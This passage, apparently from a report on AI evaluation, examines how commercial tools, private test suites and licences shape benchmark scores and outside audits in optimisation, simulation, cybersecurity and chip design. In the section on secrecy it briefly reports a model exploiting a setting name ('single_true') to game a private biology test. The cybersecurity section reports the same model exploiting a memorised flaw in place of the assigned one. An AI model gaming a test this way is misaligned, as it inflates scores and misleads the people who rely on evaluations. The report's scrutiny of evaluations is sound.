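This may affect the scores. The strongest AI met the target in 39% of all cases, but in 51% of cases on a subset of 50 tasks labelled "Hard". Letting AI models revise their programs with feedback raised the figure on that subset to 78%. The developers chose the subset partly because Gurobi had struggled with those tasks. The AI therefore often had the full hour and only a weaker plan to match, which may be why it scored higher on them.

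Gurobi is also the only optimisation solver that the AI's programs can call in FrontierOR, so a newer version could both make the scoring target harder and speed up the AI's programs. The benchmark includes separate programs that check whether a plan obeys all the rules. Someone without a licence could use them to check a saved plan and compare its value with the published Gurobi figure, but couldn't repeat the timing.

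### Free licences with a size limit

Many people first use these solvers through a free version. Gurobi's handles up to 2,000 variables and 2,000 linear constraints, and IBM's free edition of CPLEX handles up to 1,000 of each. FICO's restricted Xpress licence allows 5,000 variables and constraints combined for linear problems, according to its *Xpress Optimization License options*. For problems with squared terms, the limit drops to 200 variables for Gurobi and to 200 variables and constraints combined for Xpress.

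Those limits leave plenty of room for the golf cart problem but not for planning a route. Suppose a salesperson must visit 50 cities. If an AI uses one yes-or-no variable for each possible trip from one city to another, it needs 50 × 49 = 2,450 variables, too many for the free versions of Gurobi and CPLEX. If distances are the same in both directions, it can use one variable per pair of cities and needs only 1,225, which is within Gurobi's limit on variables but still over CPLEX's. Two correct answers to the same question could therefore get different results under the same free licence.

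Gurobi gives a clear error message when an optimization model is too large for the licence. But a scoring program that puts every crash in one category would count this error as the AI's mistake.

The free versions of these commercial solvers are of little use on industrial problems. The median FrontierOR problem has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. According to *OptSkills* (2026), the 223 tasks in MIPLIB-NL, which are made from real MIPLIB problems, reach between a thousand and a million variables and constraints. Even the expert's efficient solution to the labour-sharing task needs 96,001 variables.

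Academics are better off, because Gurobi made its software available to them and, in Mittelmann's account, forced CPLEX to do the same. Anyone can also send problems to NEOS, a public server that runs many solvers, including some commercial ones. This could be enough to check a few disputed answers, but it is less suitable for repeating a benchmark in which the AI's program calls a local copy of the solver many times.

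### The disappearing solver rankings

An evaluator who wants to replace Gurobi with another solver would want to compare the two on the same problems. Mittelmann's rankings used to provide this comparison for most major products, but vendors have gradually withdrawn from them.

Xpress was the first to leave, in 2007, when its then owner, Dash, asked Mittelmann to exclude it after he published a comparison with CPLEX. FICO later bought Xpress and asked him in 2010 to include it again. By 2018, CPLEX was in 15 of the 22 rankings, and Gurobi and Xpress were in 13 each.

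Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress all disappeared from Mittelmann's rankings after that year's meeting of INFORMS, the main American society for operations research. Gurobi had long used his results in its advertising. At the meeting it presented figures for 99 of the 240 MIPLIB problems, on which it was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress. Gurobi apologised publicly on the last day of the conference, but IBM and FICO still told Mittelmann to remove their results from every ranking. He then decided to leave out Gurobi's too.

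Gurobi's results later returned, but the company withdrew in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*. Another commercial solver, MindOpt, followed on 24 December 2024. In a statement, Gurobi said that many of the test sets were no longer the right size. It also argued that checking solutions and detecting "over-tuning" took more time and resources than the organisers had. Over-tuning means adjusting a solver to do well on the known test problems without improving it in general.

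Mittelmann's own results suggest that over-tuning is a reasonable worry. He shuffles the rows and columns of the MIPLIB problems, which leaves the mathematics unchanged but can alter how a solver searches. In October 2025, OptVerse averaged 117 seconds and COPT 133. When Mittelmann reshuffled the problems and reran the test, OptVerse averaged 173 seconds and COPT 101. OptVerse may have been tuned to the earlier order, though changes in software versions could explain part of the reversal. Either way, Mittelmann revealed the problem with a simple check, which weakens Gurobi's argument that the rankings could no longer deal with over-tuning.

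Vendors' benchmarking clauses also limit what others can publish in place of these rankings. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026) presents a compromise. GAMS, which makes modelling software that connects to many solvers, ran COPT, CPLEX and Xpress on 233 MIPLIB problems for up to ten minutes each. It then combined them into three imaginary products. The "virtual best" solver gets the best of the three results on each problem, the "virtual worst" gets the worst, and the "virtual mean" gets the average. These are some of the figures from October 2026:

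| Solver | Problems with a valid solution | Problems with a proven optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual best | 232 | 212 |
| Virtual mean | 226 | 180 |
| Virtual worst | 221 | 144 |
| HiGHS | 217 | 128 |
| cuOpt | 232 | 86 |

HiGHS proved fewer optima than even the virtual worst, so commercial solvers are still worth using for benchmarks that need proven answers to large problems. NVIDIA's open cuOpt, which runs on graphics processors, found a valid solution almost every time but proved only 86 optimal. It could help an AI produce good plans quickly, but it would be a poor choice for calculating a benchmark's correct answers.

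The virtual solvers don't show the effect of replacing one commercial product with another. Readers can't tell which of the three did best, and Gurobi, the solver used in OR-Space and FrontierOR, isn't among them. GAMS has published its scripts, so licence holders can make the comparison privately.

### Simulating physical systems

Engineers also use software to predict how heat, stress or air will behave in a design. A simulator usually divides the object into small cells and calculates approximate values for each. Smaller cells tend to give more accurate results but take longer. Two good simulators can therefore give slightly different temperatures for the same engine part, and neither can prove its answer correct in the way an optimisation solver can. Benchmark designers have to choose a reference value and decide how far an answer can be from it and still count as correct.

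*FEABench* (2025) tests whether AI models can set up such calculations in COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial physics simulator. Its developers released the code and its "Gold" problems, and the software that connects Python to COMSOL is open. But the AI agent needs COMSOL while it works, and the scorer needs it to calculate any result that depends on running the simulation. Someone without a licence can read the problems, ask a model for a solution and calculate the other scores, but can't find out whether the solution works.

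*CFDLLMBench* (2025) covers fluid dynamics, the study of how liquids and gases flow. It uses version 10 of the open simulator OpenFOAM, which anyone can install to run the same cases. The benchmark also compares AI agents with and without access to reference material, and with and without a second AI that reviews the work. An outsider could rerun those comparisons with a new model without paying for the simulator. Repeating the original scores may be harder, because five of the six language models it compares have closed weights and their providers can retire them.

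The two benchmarks set different tasks, so their results can't show whether COMSOL or OpenFOAM gives fairer scores. To find out, researchers would have to choose one physical problem, such as air flow through a heated pipe, check that expert solutions in the two programs agree within the benchmark's margin, and then give the problem to an AI in both. Even then, the AI might do worse in one program only because it knew the commands less well, as Qwen did with COPT.

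Scores from tests on an open simulator can also be too generous. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EasyFoam* that most tests of OpenFOAM agents use tutorial-level cases and mainly check whether the simulation runs. Their benchmark, ExtFoamBench, separately checks whether the run finishes, whether the calculation is numerically sound and whether the quantity the engineer wanted meets the stated criteria. They found that runs that finish often fail the other checks. For example, a simulation of a wing could finish but give a useless figure for drag.

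Yin and colleagues built both the benchmark and the agent that does best on it, so other teams should test the agent too, which they can do without buying a simulator. If developers of earlier OpenFOAM agents saved their simulation files, outsiders could apply the stricter checks to those files as well.

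## Private test suites and commercial tools in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity benchmark problems are often secret, because a good test of hacking skill may contain security flaws that attackers could still exploit. In engineering, by contrast, outsiders can usually read the problems even if they lack the software to score an answer.

Security evaluators rely on commercial tools that take programs apart or scan code. AI developers and their contractors also keep private collections of vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, and exercises built around them. Some evaluators run private simulations of company networks that an AI must work its way through. Outsiders can buy the tools, but they need the owner's cooperation to see the collections or the simulated networks.

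### Commercial and open decompilers

Compiled programs lose most of their variable names and data types, so a decompiler has to guess them. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong guess. The original function checks whether five numbers are greater than zero and returns the position of the first one that isn't. The open decompiler Angr produced tidy code but treated the numbers as unsigned, meaning never negative, so −1 was read as 4,294,967,295 and passed the check. Ghidra, also open, produced ugly code that gave the right answers. An AI given only Angr's version would probably describe the function wrongly, and an evaluator might blame the AI.

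Two benchmarks compare Ghidra with Hex-Rays, the decompiler in the commercial program IDA Pro. *DecompileBench* uses 23,400 functions from 130 open-source projects. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* uses 291 functions from GitHub and another 287 with known vulnerabilities. Both recompile the decompiled code and check whether it behaves like the original.

| Test | Hex-Rays (commercial) | Ghidra (open) |
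|---|---|---|
| DecompileBench: output compiles | 58.3% | 41.3% |
| DecompileBench: program takes the same branches | 41.8% | 27.8% |
| GitHub functions: output compiles | 81% | 75% |
| GitHub functions: same behaviour | 78% | 74% |
| Vulnerable functions: output compiles | 23% | 30% |
| Vulnerable functions: same behaviour | 19% | 27% |

Hex-Rays has a large lead over Ghidra in DecompileBench and a small one on the GitHub functions, but Ghidra does better on the vulnerable functions. As with Yosys and Design Compiler, an evaluator can't convert one tool's score into the other's with a fixed correction.

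The decompiler also affects scores for AI systems that start from its output. The general-purpose models in DecompileBench received Hex-Rays code to improve. GPT-4o-mini's versions compiled about as often as the original code, but only 25.4% behaved correctly, compared with 41.8% of the originals. The model sometimes renamed a function that the code needed to call. The compiler gave only a warning, and the program failed later because no function had the new name.

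LLM4Decompile, which refines Ghidra's output, raised the share of GitHub functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved correctly fell from 74% to 62%. The known crash disappeared in 25 of the 183 vulnerable functions that LLM4Decompile got to compile, so an analyst who tested only the new code could miss a real flaw.

LLM4Decompile, which starts from Ghidra's output, preserved the behaviour of 38% of the vulnerable functions, while SK2Decompile, which starts from Hex-Rays' output, preserved 7%. Part of the gap may come from the decompilers, because Ghidra's raw output was also better than Hex-Rays' on these functions. To compare the AI models alone, researchers would have to give them the same decompiled code, though each model may do worse on output from a tool it was not built for.

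Liu and colleagues tested five decompilers and three AI models that repaired their output. How well the repaired functions worked varied about 20-fold between the best and worst decompilers, but only 1.6-fold between the AI models. IDA, the leading commercial decompiler, ranked first and Ghidra, the leading open one, ranked second, so replacing IDA with Ghidra should make less than a 20-fold difference.

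### AI agents that read decompiled code

Security analysts often want to understand a program without making its decompiled code run. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on this task with two small programs. RPC uses a custom communication protocol, and Secrets manages encrypted files. Each model made five attempts at each program using IDA Pro 9.3, and an AI grader awarded up to seven points per attempt for correct understanding.

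GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 to 6.8 points on RPC and 6.0 to 6.2 on Secrets. The top ten of 48 human analysts averaged 6.7 on RPC and 5.5 on Secrets. The source code for both programs was already public, so some models may have seen it in training.

The researchers then took away the interactive tool and gave the models all the decompiled code at once. They repeated this with several decompilers. The table shows the average change in points compared with the interactive IDA runs. The frontier models are GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

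| Source of the code | All nine models, RPC | All nine models, Secrets | Frontier models, RPC | Frontier models, Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA Pro (commercial) | +2.09 | +0.84 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Ghidra | +1.93 | +0.20 | +0.60 | −0.53 |
| r2dec | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.67 | −0.53 |
| Angr | +1.93 | +0.40 | +1.47 | +0.20 |

On RPC, Ghidra's code helped almost as much as IDA's. On Secrets, only IDA's code produced a statistically significant gain. But Doria and colleagues compared each decompiler with the interactive runs and did not test IDA directly against Ghidra, so the 0.64-point gap between IDA and Ghidra could be due to chance. The frontier models showed no significant changes, though a test with three models and five attempts each could easily miss a modest effect.

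Angr helped as much as Ghidra on RPC, although Liu and colleagues ranked angr near the bottom for producing usable code. An AI may be able to understand code that wouldn't run, so a researcher without an IDA licence can reasonably use Ghidra to test how well a leading model understands small programs. But the same substitution could badly distort a test of recompiled code.

A commercial tool is harder to replace once its output is part of a benchmark's questions. According to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), BinMetric's creators used IDA Pro to prepare its 1,000 questions. Someone without IDA Pro could still test a new model on those questions but couldn't add more in the same way. Other researchers avoid commercial tools. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) uses Ghidra and RetDec, which are free and open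 source.

### Code scanners and unnamed products

Code scanners search source code for likely vulnerabilities, so they are natural baselines for an AI that does the same job. But researchers rarely compare new scanners with the same existing ones. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security scanners and found that papers with comparisons used about 2.5 baseline tools on average, and that 95 tools served as a baseline in only one paper. The most popular benchmark collection, from NIST, appeared in 17 papers.

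Vendors' benchmarking clauses can also make AI evaluations harder to compare if researchers respond by hiding product names, as some database papers do. Suppose a paper reports that an AI found 60 of 100 known flaws and that a commercial scanner called "Tool A" found 40. Readers can't tell whether the AI beat a market leader or an obscure product. They also can't check whether the researchers used an old version or unsuitable settings, and the vendor can't point out a mistake. If another paper also has a "Tool A", readers can't tell whether it is the same product.

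The researchers could partly fix this by publishing the 100 flaws and the AI's answers. Anyone with a scanner licence could then run a named product on the same code.

### Results in two developers' system cards

AI developers report many of their security tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines public benchmarks, OpenAI's own tests and private suites from Irregular, an outside security company. The percentages in this table come from *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release by the company noze, and the rest comes from the card.

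| Test | Who holds the tasks | Number of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Public | 41 | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | Public | 869 | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Public | 183 | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench, first attempt | Public benchmark built from private programs | 262 | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | OpenAI | | 39.0% | 11.5% |
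| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | 22 | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 226 | 86 solved | 34 solved |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | 10 | 9 solved | 6 solved |

The task counts help readers judge the private results. CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks, has only ten exercises, so Astra's nine successes against Sol's six are weak evidence that Astra is better. The average success rates over repeated attempts, 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol, are more convincing. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven in the hardest group.

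A private suite can show how one developer's models change over time, as long as its owner keeps the tasks fixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on another set of 22 small exercises, average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, while success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. But readers can't tell how the 226 FrontierCyber challenges compare with another company's private tests.

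In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results from an internal suite and from tests that include ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. OpenAI's card includes only two of the tests Anthropic names, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, among its cybersecurity benchmarks. The two companies' internal suites may test similar skills, but outsiders cannot compare their scores directly.

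ExploitGym tests whether an AI can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack in a restricted test environment. In noze's table, Fable 5.1 scores 30.4% and Sol scores 30.3%. With 869 tasks, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the two are tied. Astra's 12-point lead is too large to be sampling noise, but it could partly reflect differences in how long each company let its AI work.

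The benchmark's version matters too. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks, 29 more than OpenAI used. If OpenAI's 869 are a subset of those, Sol's score on the full set could be from 29.3% to 32.5%, depending on how many of the other 29 it would have solved. OpenAI also used an updated version that keeps the AI offline and stops it from installing extra software. For a closer comparison, both developers would have to report scores on the same version, with the same attempt and token limits.

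### One government suite for several developers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, avoids some of these problems by running its own tests on different companies' models. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in the institute's advanced suite, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

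These figures are easier to compare than scores from two system cards because a single organisation chose and graded the tasks. However, the gap between the top two models is small. If the suite had 100 tasks and each model tried them once, a score near 70% would have a standard error of almost five percentage points.

The institute also uses simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. No model had completed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. The institute warns that its networks lack some of the defences of real ones, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

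The cybersecurity capability results in OpenAI's card come from OpenAI and Irregular, not from a government institute. Private results like these can have large consequences. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert judgement, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its risk scale. The September card confirmed the rating.

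### Signs of saturation and leaked answers

Open benchmarks let outsiders inspect the tasks, but strong models can quickly reach the maximum score. Cybench has 40 exercises from four hacking competitions. hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview (*Section 3*) report that the model solved every exercise it was given on the first attempt. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 because of technical constraints, so the score on the full set is between 87.5% and 100%. According to AI World, Anthropic had already called Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in its card for Claude Opus 4.6.

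*CyberGym* (2025) is much larger, with 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. The AI receives a description of a past vulnerability and must make the flawed program fail in the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%, according to hugobowne. Mythos Preview failed about 250 tasks, but Anthropic has since released newer models, so the benchmark may now have less room to measure improvement.

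The software vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software, and some may appear in models' training data along with their fixes. So rising CyberGym scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from memorization and how much from skill.

OpenAI found more direct evidence that Astra relied on memory in ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore warns that Astra's 100% score may be inflated. ExploitGym handles such cases better because an AI judge must confirm that the attack used the intended flaw.

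To limit the effect of memorization, OpenAI built a private version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on this version, down from 100% on the public one. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but the new flaws could also be harder. The scoring also differs. The public benchmark gives partial credit for progress and combines what the AI achieved in five attempts, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full success. OpenAI could separate these effects by scoring the old and new flaws in the same way and reporting how human experts did on both.

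### How far the case for secrecy goes

The ExploitBench result supports the argument that published tasks lose value once models can learn the answers. Rewording the tasks may not prevent this, since *Agent Island* (2026) cites earlier work that found translation and paraphrasing insufficient. For some suites, the risk of misuse is a stronger reason to keep tasks private. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were previously unknown, so publishing the tasks before the software's maintainers had fixed the flaws would have given attackers a list of vulnerabilities to exploit. This reason weakens once users have installed the fixes.

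Secrecy does not stop a test from becoming too easy. SRE-Bench uses 19 programs written privately to avoid leaks, but Astra solved 99.2% of the resulting tasks within four attempts. As in chemistry, secrecy also doesn't fix design faults. In a private biology test, some early versions of Astra worked out from the name of a setting, which included the phrase "single_true", that each question had exactly one right answer. OpenAI noticed this in the models' transcripts and retired the test, but outsiders could not have found the fault themselves.

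More people can check a public test for faults. OpenAI discovered that SEC-bench Pro's public grader could not reliably determine whether an AI had found the intended flaw. The company used a stricter check for Astra and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers, who can now correct it for everyone.

Much of what readers need to interpret a private score would be of little use to an attacker:

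| Detail | What it would tell readers | Risk in publishing it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks and attempts | Whether a gap could be chance | Very low | OpenAI gives the size of each Irregular suite |
| Human scores | How hard the tasks are for experts | Very low | OpenAI gives them for several biology tests |
| Tool and benchmark versions | Whether two tests used the same setup | Low | Doria and colleagues name IDA Pro 9.3 |
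| Scoring rules | What counts as success | Low, if they contain no answers | OpenAI explains partial credit in ExploitBench |
| Sample tasks | Whether the tasks are realistic and fair | High for unfixed flaws, much lower for old ones | Public benchmarks publish theirs |

The most obvious omission from OpenAI's cybersecurity results is human scores. On 322 virology questions, OpenAI reports that experts averaged 22.1% and Astra scored 55.8%, which shows that the questions are difficult and that Astra did far better than a typical expert. Without human scores for FrontierCyber, readers can't tell whether solving 86 of 226 challenges is better or worse than a good human team would do in the same time.

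One sentence about the test setup can also change how readers interpret a result. Astra successfully attacked a widely used web browser after 29 hours, while OpenAI's experts watched without helping. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI disclosed these details without naming the browser or explaining the attack.

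Publishing sample tasks requires more care. The owner of a private suite could retire a few exercises each year, wait until users had patched the affected software, and then publish the tasks with the AI's answers and the grader's decisions. Outsiders could check these for mistakes while the remaining tasks stayed secret. The owner should choose the published tasks at random, since a hand-picked sample could make the suite look better than it is.

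Most outsiders can't check the highest scores, even on a fully public benchmark. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic limits that model to vetted organisations, and OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced security capabilities at first. noze points out that OpenAI measured Astra's best security scores without the safeguards in the public version. A researcher who ran ExploitGym on the public version might therefore get a lower score because Astra refused some tasks, and would have to count refusals separately from failed attempts.

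## What an outside auditor can check, and on what terms

In a third-party audit, someone independent of both the AI's developer and the scoring tool's vendor checks a claim. Few outsiders can get everything they need to repeat a test of a commercial AI system, but an auditor with only part of the material can still catch some false claims. Which ones the auditor can catch depends largely on what the licences allow.

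Suppose a vendor announces that its AI agent cut a chip's area by 10%. An auditor might get any of five levels of access, each including the ones above it in the table.

| What the auditor has | False claims it would catch | False claims it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The published score | Bad arithmetic, or a percentage with no clear starting point | An unfair comparison, a broken circuit, invented figures |
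| The AI's output and the tool's logs | Different settings for the old and new circuits | Edited logs, or runs that the vendor left out |
| A new score from an open tool | A circuit that no longer does its job | A saving that a commercial tool would have made anyway |
| A licensed rerun with the vendor's scripts | A saving that came from the tool or its settings | Hand-picked designs, or repairs by engineers |
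| The AI, the tool and all the data | Hand-picking, human help, memorised answers | Poor results on designs the vendor has never had |

### The 10% claim at each level

With only the announcement, the auditor can at least ask what the 10% refers to. If memories fill 60% of the chip and the AI shrank only the logic in the other 40% by 10%, the whole chip became 4% smaller. The percentage also depends on which area the vendor divides by. A fall from 100,000 to 90,000 square micrometres is a saving of 10% of the original area, but a vendor that divides by the new area can report 11%.

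Readers often have only a reported score. In January 2025, ChipAgents, which sells AI agents for chip design, announced a leading score on the second version of VerilogEval. The benchmark is open, so anyone can run another model on it, but the score alone doesn't let readers check the agent's answers or find out how many attempts it took.

Suppose the vendor in the example now releases the old and new Verilog, the tool's logs and the netlists, which list every gate in each circuit and how the gates connect. The auditor can recalculate the area without a synthesis licence, as long as the size of each gate is public. If the new circuit has 20,000 gates of 2 square micrometres each and 10,000 gates of 5, its area is 40,000 + 50,000 = 90,000 square micrometres, which matches the vendor's figure.

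The auditor can see from the logs, however, that the synthesis tool ran in its ordinary mode on the old code and in its strongest mode on the AI's code. The comparison was therefore unfair, but the auditor does not know how much of the saving came from the change of mode.

Next, the auditor runs both versions through the open tool Yosys. The area falls from 160,000 to 145,600 square micrometres, a saving of 9%, and an equivalence check confirms that the two circuits behave identically, so the AI didn't save space by dropping a function. But a stronger tool might have found much of that 9% by itself, especially in well-known arithmetic blocks. *The Art of Beating the Odds with Predictor-Guided Random Design Space Exploration* (2025) notes that open tools lag furthest behind on these blocks. More specialised open programs than Yosys exist, but they take a lot of expertise to configure.

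An auditor cannot check some claims with an open tool. If the agent had only adjusted the commercial tool's settings, for example, the old and new Verilog would be identical, and Yosys would report no change.

An auditor with a licence and the vendor's scripts can run both versions in the tool's strongest mode. If the old code now produces a circuit of 94,000 square micrometres and the AI's code still produces one of 90,000, the AI's saving is 4,000 / 94,000, or about 4.3%. The other 6,000 of the 10,000 square micrometres that the vendor advertised came from the tool's settings.

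With full access, the auditor can find out how the vendor chose its example. Suppose the vendor tried the agent on ten blocks, each with an area of 94,000 square micrometres in the strongest mode. The agent saved 4,000 square micrometres on the block in the announcement and an average of 500 on the other nine. The total saving is 4,000 + 9 × 500 = 8,500 out of 940,000, or 0.9%. The auditor could also check whether engineers had repaired the agent's code and whether the agent's training data included a better version of the circuit.

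Even then, the agent might do worse on another company's chips. According to *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), AI models often fail to adapt to new designs or manufacturing processes, and this is among the main obstacles in the field. The report also mentions that models are hard to adapt when the tools change. An auditor with full access should therefore spend much of the time on designs the vendor hasn't seen, and repeat some runs with a newer version of the tool.

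### What the vendors claim for their own agents

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all promote AI agents for chip design, and their claims are usually less specific than the 10% in the example. On 26 July, Synopsys (2026) announced an agent that plans and runs checks on a chip design. The next day, Synopsys (2026) announced another, developed with Microsoft, that finds and fixes faults. Cadence reports results from early users of its ChipStack agent. Siemens (2026) added agents that prepare cell libraries, the files that describe a process's gates to other tools. In 2025, Siemens claimed a 10% improvement in power, performance and area (PPA) for Aprisa AI, part of its chip-layout software.

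| Product | Claim | Basis the vendor gives |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys verification agent | Up to 50 times faster to checked RTL, with 20% more coverage | Compared with "traditional" workflows without the company's agent technology |
| Synopsys debugging agent | Up to 40% less time per cycle | "Initial results" |
| Cadence ChipStack | Up to 10 times the productivity | Early use at more than 10 customers |
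| Siemens library agents | More than 10 times faster | "Production-proven results" on libraries for advanced processes |
| Siemens Aprisa AI | 10 times the productivity, 10% better PPA | Digital designs in general |

The July press releases about Synopsys' verification agent and Siemens' agents cite no independent test. Synopsys said customers were still evaluating its agents and that it planned to make them available in the second half of 2026. Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* compares the three companies' announcements, but its performance figures come from the vendors.

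"Up to" makes several of these claims almost impossible to disprove. If one ChipStack customer became ten times as productive and all the others improved by 10%, Cadence's statement would still be true. SiliconANGLE's *Cadence announces ChipStack ‘Super Agent’ system for chip design and verification* (2026) drops the qualification and gives the speed-up as a factor of 10. For the Synopsys debugging agent, Futurum Group gives a range of 25–40%, which is more useful than the maximum alone.

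The 20% coverage figure has two possible meanings. If the old tests exercised 70% of a design, 20% more could mean 90% (20 percentage points) or 84% (a fifth more than before). Siemens' 10% for PPA is even less clear because it covers power, performance and area. An agent that cut power by 30% and left the other two unchanged would have an average improvement of 10%, but it wouldn't fit any more circuits on a chip.

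Footnotes help in some cases. Synopsys claims that its circuit simulator PrimeSim runs up to 18 times faster, and according to a fairly clear footnote, the company compared total running time with and without graphics processors. An auditor could repeat that test given the same circuits and machines. Synopsys also claims up to three times the productivity for its agents on analog circuits, but according to the footnote, the threefold gain comes from an existing layout tool that the agents use. A reader can't tell how much the agents themselves add.

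Customer quotations are weak evidence too. Siemens quotes a design manager at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, who says a new layout analyser helps cut debugging of complex blocks "by weeks". In the next sentence, the manager says the team is "planning to test and validate the advantages". The manager may well have tried the product already, but the company had not finished checking its benefits.

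### Vendors that sell both the AI and the tool that checks it

Siemens describes its agents as "self-verifying" because they check their decisions with the company's established design software. For cell libraries, the agents generate and verify the files by running programs from one Siemens product family, Solido.

This is a sensible way to build an agent, because a simulation of a circuit is much better evidence than a language model's assessment of its own work. Siemens also has a strong reason to keep these programs accurate, since its customers rely on them when they spend huge sums manufacturing chips. A vendor is unlikely to distort a tool's measurements to make an AI product look better.

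The conflict of interest is less serious in the measurement itself than in the vendor's choices of which designs to test, which older workflow to compare with, what settings to use and which results to announce. In the invented example, the synthesis tool reported every area correctly, but the 10% claim was still wrong.

An agent may also adapt to the quirks of the tool that guides it, as the AI in the CktEvo study seems to have done. If an agent has practised on Synopsys tools, a rerun in Synopsys's Design Compiler could repeat the inflated result. Scoring the circuits with a rival vendor's tool would reveal this, but the vendors' contracts restrict that kind of comparison most.

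Smaller AI companies can have a different problem, which is that they depend on their competitors' tools. According to Sacra, a company-research site, ChipAgents' system calls tools such as Synopsys VCS and Cadence Xcelium, and both of those vendors now sell competing agents. ChipAgents may have negotiated an exception to Synopsys' ban on developing competing products, but a start-up still has good reason not to publish test results that make a supplier look bad if it can't easily replace that supplier.

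NVIDIA is not neutral either. Futurum Group reports that all three vendors built their new agents on NVIDIA's AI software. Siemens' release says that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra leads the open models in tests of RTL writing with an agent called ACE-RTL. NVIDIA researchers also developed ACE-RTL, and the release gives neither a score nor the benchmark's name. The ranking may be right, but an auditor would want to see it repeated with another developer's agent.

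### Who has the tools, and what an audit would cost

Tool vendors are the best equipped to check a claim about chip design, but they are also the least independent. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) points out that they already have the programs' source code, internal netlists and the evaluators they use in production. Chip companies and large AI developers hold commercial licences, but they bought them to design products and may not be free to publish comparisons.

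Large universities are more plausible auditors, though they could easily lose access to the tools. Guthaus and colleagues report that even discounted chip-design tools cost universities significantly more than other software, and that many universities were proposing to stop buying them. Universities also need staff to install the tools, manage the licences and keep the manufacturing data up to date. Where a university can't afford such staff, professors often do this work.

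Researchers who depend on a vendor's goodwill have a harder time criticizing it. Guthaus and colleagues warn that if researchers lose the tools they need after doing something that affects a company, that area of research becomes "fundamentally off limits" to them. A professor who publishes an unwelcome audit could also put colleagues' teaching and research at risk.

A government body would face less risk because it could pay commercial rates instead of depending on an academic discount. Guthaus and colleagues recommended a National Chip Design Center in the United States to support shared tools and training. They suggested that it, or a similar institution, could manage licences and proprietary information for many universities. They proposed the centre for education and research, but AI audits would need most of the same staff and contracts.

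Nobody can reliably price a chip-design audit from public information. Vendors negotiate commercial licence fees privately, and Guthaus and colleagues give no figures for the academic discounts. An auditor in chemistry can look up at least one price, since a seller lists the NIST mass-spectrum library at $2,850.

Suppose an auditor tests an old and a new version of ten blocks, and runs each version three times because results vary. That makes 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 runs. At 72 hours each, the longest wait that Google's researchers reported for one layout, the audit would use 4,320 hours of licence time, which is 180 days with one copy of the tool or 18 days with ten.

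Running ten copies for 18 days uses about half a year of one copy's time, the same as running one copy for 180 days. If a copy costs P per year and the vendor charges by the day, the fee is about 0.5P in both cases. If the vendor sells only year-long licences, an auditor who needs ten copies to finish in 18 days pays 10P, about 20 times as much. The length of the contract could therefore affect the cost more than the size of the discount does.

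This estimate covers one tool. A full rerun may need separate licences for synthesis, layout and checking, as well as manufacturing data and several weeks of an engineer's time. An audit that stops after synthesis would be far cheaper. If each run took an hour, all 60 would take two and a half days with one copy of the tool.

An academic licence might bring the fee close to zero, but it may not cover a sponsored audit. An auditor should get written confirmation that it does before starting, because the university could lose access to its tools if the audit turns out not to be covered.

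### Ways to give auditors access

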